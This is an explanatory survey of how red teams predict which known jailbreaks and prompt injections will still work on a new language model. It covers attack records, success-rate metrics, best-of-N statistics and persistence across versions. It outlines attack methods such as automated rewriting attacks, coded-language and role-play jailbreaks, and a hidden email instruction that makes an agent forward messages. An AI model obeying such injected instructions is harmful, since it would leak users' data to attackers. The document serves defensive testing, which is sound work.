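# Predicting Which Known Attacks Will Succeed on a New AI Model Before Release

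## What is being predicted and why testers need a prediction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive safety training so that they refuse certain requests, like those for help building a weapon. Some ways of asking still get past this training, so before a release, the developer's staff and outside specialists attack the new model, a practice known as red teaming. Red teams have built up large collections of known attacks, which are prompts, templates and methods that have broken the safeguards of at least one earlier model. They want to know which of these attacks still work on a new model, but they often have to estimate this because they cannot run them all.

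The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, used software to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a recipe. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

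Both of those were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, and its victim is the user. The attacker plants an instruction in material read by an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a mailbox or a browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages to a stranger. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. When a user asks for a summary of their inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages.

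The judge that decides whether an attack worked may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used two judges in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. The keyword judge counted any response of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 phrases typical of refusals. The other judge, the small language model GPT-4o-mini, answered yes or no when asked whether the response gave substantive help. The keyword judge counted more responses as successes, so an attack success rate (the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful) means little without knowing the judge and the number of tries.

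An attack transfers when it was found on one model, the source, and also succeeds on another, the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as transferring if the judge finds harmful behaviour in both models' responses to it. The paper cites an early case in which prompts built against the open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Collections of known attacks are useful for testing a new model because some of the attacks transfer, but testers need to predict which ones will succeed because not all of them do.

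### A table with an empty column

The problem can be set out as a table in which each row is a known attack, each column is an earlier model, and each cell holds the result of trying that attack on that model. The new model is an empty column. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) provides a very small real example by reporting how often two models gave unsafe answers to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. These are the English figures, with a last column added for an untested model.

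| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 4% | 6% | ? |
| "Logic" jailbreak | 61% | 6% | ? |
| "Andrius25" jailbreak | 15% | 0% | ? |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 had been the new model and testers had results only for GPT-4o. If they had assumed the same results for Claude Sonnet 4, they would have correctly ranked the logic jailbreak above the other one, but they would have expected it to work 61% of the time. It worked 6% of the time, no more often than asking without a jailbreak. Results for the same model can also vary by language. The Andrius25 jailbreak never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but worked 45% of the time in Chinese.

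Tables used in practice are much bigger. Helm and colleagues sent 2,622 attack prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, collected about 215,000 responses, and had complete results for 79 of the models. Developers also keep private tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those models do badly on the set because the attackers targeted them. Each prompt in such a table was included because it broke an earlier model, so a new model can look stronger than its predecessors partly because nobody has targeted it yet.

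### Three different questions

People ask three things about the empty column, and the answers do not follow from one another.

The new model's overall susceptibility is a single number, the average down the column. Helm and colleagues estimate it by comparing the new model's responses to a few probe prompts with the stored responses of earlier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead measures susceptibility as the amount of money an attacker would need to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Across four leading models, this cost varied more than a hundredfold. A number like this helps a developer decide how much defensive work a model needs, but it does not show which attacks will succeed, since two models can each fall to 30% of the same set without having one successful attack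 in common.

Predicting which attacks will succeed requires a separate estimate for each attack. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on two things a tester can measure, how strong the jailbreak is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. The estimates can and should differ between attacks even when the overall rate is low, because a tester who knows only the overall rate can't tell where to start. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall, but in 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding agents, and 0.0% for agents that use other tools.

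Testers also need to decide the order in which to run tests. A ranking can be right even when every probability behind it is wrong, as with the logic jailbreak above. It also depends on factors other than the chance of success, such as the price of a test and the harm an attack would do. OpenAI prioritizes attacks that attackers can reuse broadly, but keeps narrower ones if they enable an important step towards severe harm. Software engineers have long faced the same choice after every change to a program, and their methods of regression test selection and defect prediction partly apply here.

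### Why testers do not simply run everything

The cost of a full rerun is the number of attacks multiplied by the number of tries per attack, the number of model configurations, and the price of one try.

Testing takes many attempts because a model's answer can change from one try to the next. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for a single configuration.

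Each attempt also costs more when the model is run as an agent. Each run needs a working environment, such as a code repository or a mailbox, and the agent may take hundreds of steps in it. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times while trying to reach one goal, such as encrypting a victim's files inside a sealed-off computer. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark of how agents adapt to unfolding world events, puts the cost of one long run at about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. It is not a security test, and many attack tests are shorter, so these figures are probably nearer the top of the range for attack tests than the middle.

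Many known attacks are skills rather than stored text, and only a person can adapt them to the new model. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Claude Fable 5.1. VentureBeat reported that more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on the older GPT-5. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

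All this multiplies because a model is rarely used in only one configuration, meaning a particular combination of weights (the numbers that training produces), system prompt (the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation) and tools. Helm and colleagues took one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, and changed only the system prompt, 100 times. The share of attack prompts that succeeded ranged from 22% to 80%. Large commercial models also vary. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the one used on the company's own website. In the Gray Swan tests, a safety filter sent roughly half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone testing the product was partly testing the older model. A result from one configuration is evidence about the others,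 but it does not establish how they will behave.

### When no prediction is needed

Some full reruns are cheap, and in those cases it makes sense to do them. The largest experiment in Helm and colleagues' paper took about 1.5 million model calls and cost about $1,000, although they call full evaluation of every configuration impractical. The exchanges were short, and many used inexpensive models. Discovering attacks with *AutoRISE* (2026), a system in which an AI agent develops attack strategies, cost about $116, and running the finished set against one more model cost between $1 and $3. At the larger end, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on two Anthropic models, with a second check of every apparent success.

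Trying 2,000 attacks ten times each on five configurations would take 100,000 tries. These would cost about $70 at the price Helm and colleagues paid per call, but $5 million at $50 a run. Testers don't need a forecast to save $70, so the reason to predict is almost entirely to avoid the cost of agents, expert labour and expensive models.

Developers already rerun old attacks where they can. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning old tests after a change (regression testing) to make sure that the company's safeguards still cover all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But this uses people and machines that are also needed to test new attacks. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and its searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that the historical set did not contain. A good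 ranking of the old attacks saves time that testers can spend on that search.

### How to score a prediction

Testers can judge a prediction with a few standard measures. These capture different qualities, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and observed values, suits predictions of overall susceptibility. If a tester predicts success rates of 30%, 10% and 50% for three models and then observes 20%, 15% and 65%, the misses are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the mean absolute error is 10 points. For models that resist most attacks, the error can be small even when the prediction is poor, because all the rates are close to zero and any guess near zero will be close. Helm and colleagues saw lower errors under their stricter judge for this reason. A fair test compares the prediction's error with the error of a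 simple guess, such as the average rate for earlier models.

Testers can score a selection of attacks by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected attacks that succeed, and recall is the share of all successful attacks that the selection contains. Suppose 20 out of 100 known attacks would succeed on the new model. A tester picks 25, and 15 of them succeed. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Picking all 100 would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%.

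Precision and recall change at each step down a ranked list. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarizes them in one number, with a maximum of 1. If only the first and third of six ranked attacks succeed, precision is 1 at the first success and two thirds at the second. Averaging the two, a common way to calculate the area, gives 0.83. A random ranking of a long list has an AUPRC of about the share of successes in the list, so the score can't be interpreted without knowing that share. Helm and colleagues ranked models instead of attacks, to find the most susceptible quarter. Their method reached an AUPRC of 0.94 with 50 probe prompts, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking.

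AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. The same six attacks contain two successes and four failures, which make eight success-failure pairs. The success ranks higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. A random ranking scores 0.5, no matter how rare successes are.

That last property can mislead when successes are very rare, as they are on the strongest current models. In the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 worked 0.1% of the time. Suppose ten of 1,000 attacks work, and a ranking puts 40 failures first, then the ten successes, then the remaining failures. Its AUROC is high, at 0.96, but its AUPRC is 0.12, and a team with time for only the first 40 tests would find none of the attacks that work.

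## Recording past attacks so that they can be compared

Any prediction about a new model starts from an attack record, which holds the results of known attacks on earlier models and the conditions of each test. Those conditions are often missing. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered evaluation results for more than 22,000 models in 31 formats and checked which details each format included. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and only 27% named the service that ran the model. Most of these were not security tests, but such gaps make results of any kind hard to compare. LLaMA 65B, for example, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluators used different testing software.

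*JailbreakBench* (2024) was an early public store of attack results. It kept most of the data needed for prediction: the prompts, the responses, the judge's verdicts, and each attack's settings and query count.

### What each entry should hold

An entry describes one attack on one configuration of one model. The last column of this table is an invented example.

| Field | What to store | Example |
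|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text as sent, and every response | Prompt 412, responses 1–20 |
| Attack group | The template or strategy it shares with other attacks | Role-play, template 7 |
| Model version | The dated version, not the product name | Model M, 3 March 2026 |
| System prompt | The full text, or "none" | Customer service, version 2 |
| Surrounding filters | Which filters were on, and which one blocked a try | Input filter on, blocked 4 tries |
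| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, and the service that ran the model | Temperature 1, 2,000 tokens |
| Number of tries | Tries, successes, and the rule for stopping | 20 tries fixed in advance, 1 success |
| Judge | Its version, instructions, temperature and definition of success | Judge J, temperature 0 |
| Date | When the test ran | 9 March 2026 |
| Severity | How much harm the response could do | Usable instructions |

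Each record needs a separate field for filters because an attack blocked by a filter leads to a different prediction than one refused by the model. If a filter blocked the attack, the model behind it may still be vulnerable, and the next model may ship with a different filter.

Testers should keep the responses because they may not be able to produce them again, even at temperature 0, where many people assume a model always gives the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.5% of the time.

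Stored responses also let a tester replace the judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of success in seven jailbreak studies. One study uses a keyword judge, while another has a model score responses from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policy. *JailMeter* counts an attack as successful only if the response completely answers the harmful question. Results under these definitions can't be compared directly, but a tester who has the responses can run one judge over all of them.

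The judge's settings also affect the measured success rate. In one test, Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated it harmful ten times in a row. Crescendo, an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 86% of prompts with the judge at temperature 0 and on 32% at temperature 1. They ask every study to report the judge's temperature and how many times an attack had to succeed, both during the attacker's search and during the tester's measurement.

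The record should list severity separately from success, because a yes-or-no judgment doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a working recipe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures whether it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. Recording both scores shows when a response condemns an act but still explains how to do it.

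### Four levels at which to store an attack

Testers can store an attack as exact text, as a template, as a strategy or as an automated procedure. Each level loses something.

Attacks recorded as exact text are the easiest to compare across models, because a tester can send every model the same prompt. But each prompt covers only one wording of one request. If the developer has trained the new model to refuse that wording, the prompt will fail even though a slightly reworded version might work. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that the weakness is gone.

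A template is fixed wording with a gap for the harmful request, so a tester can try the same trick on hundreds of requests. An overall success rate doesn't show which requests the template worked on. A template that works 30% of the time may work on nearly every fraud request and no weapons request. Testers can keep this information by storing a result for each request.

A strategy is a description in words, such as "present the request as part of a story". Human testers can adapt it to any model, but it leaves out details that may have made the attack work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss using AI agents that rebuild published attacks as working programs. The agents rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code. The rebuilt attacks had an average success rate of 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it.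 Leaving out the code lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points for an attack that was mostly a template and 49 points for one with many supporting components. The code mostly added small choices, such as default settings and the exact format of the prompt.

An automated procedure is a program that writes attack prompts, often by reading the target's answers and revising. Recording the procedure preserves the whole method, but each run can produce different prompts, so the record also needs the program's version, its budget and the model that writes the prompts. A success on a new model shows that the procedure found a prompt that works there, not that an old prompt still works. Results also vary between faithful copies of a procedure. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates ranging from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it and an average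 absolute difference of 5.7 points. If a procedure does 5 points worse on a new model after someone has rewritten the code, the new code may be the reason.

The best practice is to store the exact text of each attack and label it with its template, strategy and procedure. Testers can group exact prompts later, but they can't recover the prompts from a group average. They also need a rule for labeling attacks that combine several tricks. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, has 17 mechanism categories and assigns each attack only to its dominant one.

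### How the number of tries changes the result

Suppose an attack has a chance p of working on each try. It fails on one try with probability 1 − p, and on k independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack with a 5% chance of success per try has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The same attack on the same model could therefore have a recorded success rate of 5% or 40%, depending on whether the rate is for one try or for ten.

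Published comparisons have mixed up success rates measured over different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for its new method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single try with its final prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own test of a smaller Llama 2 model at a high temperature, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded within 50 tries 83% of the time.

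The formula holds for one attack with a fixed chance of success and independent tries. If testers put in an average over many attacks whose chances differ, the answer will be too high. Take 100 attacks that average a 5% chance per try. If each has a 5% chance, about 40 of them will work within ten tries. If ten have a 50% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 5%, but only about ten will work. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each attack and then average the results.

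It also doesn't hold when the attacker learns from each failure, since later tries are then more likely to succeed. A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, 63% of attacks that never work will appear to have worked within 100 tries.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict an attack's success rate over many tries by modelling how its chance of success on a single try varies between requests. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which the attack has still not succeeded after N tries then falls roughly as N^(−α), a power law with a fixed exponent α. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted success rates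 at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, as one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single try but stronger by 15 tries.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 tries per request on small open models and found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the tries removes about 7% of the unbroken requests, and at an exponent of 2 it removes three quarters. A power law fitted to a few tries will therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. Biroli's own method, fitted on up to 100 tries, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and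 2 on the two models tested. The evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from attacks that make random changes, so it may not apply to the largest models or to attackers who revise their prompts. On one of the models the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, so modest extrapolation looks safer than extrapolating a hundredfold.

### One attack with many settings

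Most automated attacks have settings, and a paper may report only the result from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should publish success across all the settings they tried, which they call distributional attack success. They tested PAIR, in which one model attacks another and rewrites its prompt after each answer. They ran it on 100 harmful requests in each of nine settings, which combined three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code.

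| Attack and target | Settings | Best setting | Average setting | Broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They propose two measures to go with the best result. The first, variant sensitivity, is the gap between the best and average settings, divided by the best. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean every setting worked equally well. The second, union coverage, is in the last column of the table.

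Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best setting's result matters, since attackers will use that setting, but point out that an attacker who tries several settings will break more requests than the best one does alone. They attribute the increase to different instructions breaking different requests. Their figures don't establish this, because the combined result also had more tries. With three rounds of rewriting, the three sets of instructions broke 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B, and 88% between them. Three independent runs with those rates would break about 93% between them, so extra tries alone could account for the increase.

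The case for recording every setting is still strong. A tester who stores only the best one will overestimate how well the attack will work on the next model, partly because the highest of many noisy results is usually a lucky one. The best setting can also change with the target. Bijection learning worked best on Mistral-7B with a single teaching example, but the same setting succeeded on only 1% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B.

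### Two versions of one benchmark

Even careful records are hard to compare, as the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, from an industry and academic consortium, shows. In version 1.0, eight open-weight models were given 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. In version 0.5, the increase was 19.8 percentage points.

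Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions. The choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. To compare two such records, testers would need to run some of the same attacks on some of the same models in both, and use one judge for all the responses.

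The judge is also a problem within version 1.0. On a set of responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, twice the share it did report. It presumably made fewer mistakes on the benchmark's responses, but these numbers don't show how many fewer, or for which models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable models but reports 60% attack success on one and 46% on the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A record should therefore include the judge's error rates for each model and attack group.

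The record should also include results without attacks, to show how much an attack changed the rate of unsafe responses. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. If only the rates under attack were recorded, the two subjects would look almost equally vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Failures that nobody recorded

A record of only the successful attacks gives misleading predictions. Suppose a team tries 100 role-play attacks, of which ten work, and 12 attacks that use a code, of which six work. If the team saves only the successes, the record contains ten role-play attacks and six coded ones, so role-play looks like the better place to start. With the failures included, the success rate is 10% for role-play and 50% for codes.

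Leaving out the hardest cases also makes a model look weaker than it is. When Biroli estimated the resistance of Llama-3.1-8B without the requests that had produced fewer than three successes, the typical chance of success per try was about 13%. It was about 6% in a fit that included every request and treated those that never succeeded as having a low but unknown chance rather than zero. To do the same, testers need to know how many tries were behind each failure. An attack with a 5% chance per try will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence against such a chance, whereas 1,000 would nearly rule it out.

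Stopping at the first success causes a similar error. If testers then divide that one success by the number of tries, an attack with a true success rate of 5% will have an average recorded rate of about 16%. Some prompts collected this way succeeded once by luck and fail when rerun on the same model. Testers can avoid the error by fixing the number of tries in advance and completing them all.

An attack record should distinguish attacks that failed from those that nobody tried or that never ran properly. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that one model's official answers to a reasoning test were blank and had scored zero, while their own run produced real answers. In an attack record, a blank response would look like a refusal, and anyone using the record to make a later prediction would mistake a software fault for evidence that the model was safe.

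## How long attacks keep working across versions of a model

The simplest prediction about a new model is that attacks that worked on its predecessor will also work on it. Testing this requires attacks that have been tried on successive releases from the same developer. Some researchers rerun the same attack procedure from scratch on each version, while others send every version the same stored prompts, and the two methods can give different results.

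### Running the same procedure on each version

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind, later revised to cover 33 versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It used three automated attacks, PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, and GPT-4 judged the responses. TAP rewrites prompts much as PAIR does, but it tries several lines of rewriting and screens each prompt before sending it. GPTFuzz randomly changes jailbreak templates written by people.

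The table gives the share of harmful requests that each GPT version rejected under each attack, so a higher number means a safer model.

| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 34% | 55% | 69% |
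| GPT-4, January 2024 | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55% | 23% | 35% |

In five of the seven updates within a product line, such as from one GPT-4 version to the next, the new version resisted all three attacks better than the old one. In the other two, it resisted all three worse. So if one old attack starts working again after an update, testers have some reason to recheck the others. The sizes of the changes varied a lot, though. Between January and April 2024, GPT-4's rejection rate fell by 40 percentage points under GPTFuzz and by 5 under PAIR. When the product line changed in May 2024, the results for the three attacks didn't all move in the same direction. GPT-4o was slightly better than the last GPT-4 against GPTFuzz but far worse against the other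 two.

Llama and Qwen upgrades also gave mixed results. Between the small chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rejection rate rose from 43% to 59% under PAIR but fell from 76% to 68% under GPTFuzz. The change also varied with the subject of the request. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports that from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the attack success rate fell from 10% to 1% for requests about malicious software but rose from 0% to 11% for requests about illegal activities.

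An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the results are so uneven because the same safety training can block some attacks much better than others. They gave a small Qwen2 model extra safety training on about 20,000 examples. Its rejection rate rose from 17% to 86% under PAIR and from 16% to 91% under TAP, but only from 14% to 44% under GPTFuzz. The training also made the model worse at ordinary work, with accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative falling from 84% to 52%.

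To restore lost usefulness, a developer may relax the training and make old attacks work again. Something like this may have happened to GPT-3.5. Its November 2023 version was the hardest to jailbreak and scored 19% on the same review test, while the January 2024 version was easier to jailbreak and scored 74%. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused the November drop in accuracy, but they couldn't inspect OpenAI's training. They also found that the November version often ignored instructions about how to format its answers, and a model that follows instructions badly may also fail to follow a jailbreak.

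A developer can also update a model without changing its name. Liu and colleagues tested "gpt-3.5-turbo" every week in early 2024, using inputs designed to cause classification errors. The results shifted in the week of February 16, when OpenAI switched that name to a newer version.

Because all three attacks revise their prompts for each target, these results don't show how long a particular prompt lasts.

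### Sending the same prompts to each version

Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and sent the same 660 prompts to four Llama models and eight GPT models. Overall, the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and the decline was clearest among models in the same family.

Fixed prompts are at a disadvantage on a new model, which may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini for methods that needed a target model, so some prompts suited those models in particular. The disadvantage is probably greatest for multi-turn attacks like Crescendo, which builds each message on the target's previous reply. Stored Crescendo messages respond to an old model's replies and may make little sense after a new model's. The two studies also used different models and judges, so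 we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from fixing the prompts.

Some attacks fail because the model isn't capable enough. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models can look safer than larger ones because they fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and produce something useless. In what looks like an extreme case, Liu and colleagues found that the base version of the smallest Llama 2, which had no training in refusing requests, "rejected" 89% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 43% for the chat version. The base version probably failed to give usable answers. If an attack failed on the last model for this reason, it may work better on a more capable successor, so testers should record whether a failure was a refusal or an unusable answer.

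Changing the judge can also make an attack seem to have stopped working. Huang and colleagues found that several methods did much worse in their tests than in the papers that introduced them. They attribute this to rewriting, which can move a prompt so far from the original question that the model gives a cooperative but harmless answer. Their judge doesn't count that answer as a success, but a lenient one does. The same effect could explain why, in Liu and colleagues' data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected 63% of requests under TAP but only 54% without an optimized jailbreak.

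Errors by an automated judge matter more as attacks become less successful. Huang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 330 responses, excluding obvious refusals. Its scores imply that it counted 9 of the 257 unsuccessful responses (3.5%) as successes. If an old attack appears to work 2% of the time on a new model, someone should read the responses before concluding that it still works.

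### What developers report about successive models

Developers have results for much newer models, and OpenAI's come closest to a proper rerun. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% in the same set, so the share that got past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures don't show how many of the unrefused requests got useful answers. The comparison also favors Astra if the set includes prompts that OpenAI chose because they had worked on earlier models.

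OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the gain to new safety training and describes a program of internal and external jailbreak testing, with fixes for what the testers find. So an attack that OpenAI knows about is probably less likely to keep working than one that has stayed private, and an attack record should note which attacks the developer has seen. Researchers can also retest an attack after reporting it, as He and Li did with GPT-5.6 Sol in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026).

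Prompt injection has also become less successful against newer Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, the rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). The coding tests used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the target. Fable 5 was therefore harder to break with fresh effort, but the tests did not measure how many of the prompts that broke Opus 4.8 would still have worked.

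Many other pairs of figures can't be compared. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, but partly on the basis of a new benchmark, whose scores can't be compared directly with those published for older models. Test conditions can also matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time with safeguards on and 78.6% with them off. Comparing one model's interface figure with the next model's coding figure would therefore show a large improvement even if the models were equally vulnerable.

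A developer's newer models sometimes do worse on safety tests than its older ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* points to a similar decline at OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, below GPT-5.1 Instant.

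These are all overall rates. They would be far more useful to testers if developers also published how many of the attacks that worked on the old model still worked on the new one.

### Time to find a new jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how many hours an expert needs to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tests behind the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. It broke the first system using a weakness that was already public. The second took roughly 40 times as long, and the team had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI doesn't name the systems or say that the same company made both, so the rise may reflect a difference between two companies as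 much as progress over time.

When the effort needed to break a model rises 40-fold, the number of old attacks that still work may fall by a very different factor, because search time depends on the first success, while survival is the share of all known attacks that still work. Suppose a tester has 100 known attacks, each with an independent 2% chance of working on the new model. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A tester who tries them all will probably break the model quickly, even though about 98 of the 100 no longer work. Conversely, every old attack could fail and the tester could still find a new one in ten minutes. Search time also depends on the tester's skill, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

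Experts would normally try public jailbreaks first, so the 7-hour result suggests that none of the ones they tried worked as a universal jailbreak on the second system. Some may still have worked on individual requests.

AISI's other results suggest that old attacks do not become less effective simply because models improve. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Across the models in one public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that a model's resistance depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into defenses. A tester should therefore lower the estimate for an old attack based on evidence of that work, not on the new model's greater capability.

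### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

A study of insecure code offers a useful way to classify old attacks. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write 380,800 short programs and ran each one against an input designed to exploit a particular flaw. For each type of flaw, they tracked the share of working programs that were insecure across three successive versions of seven model families.

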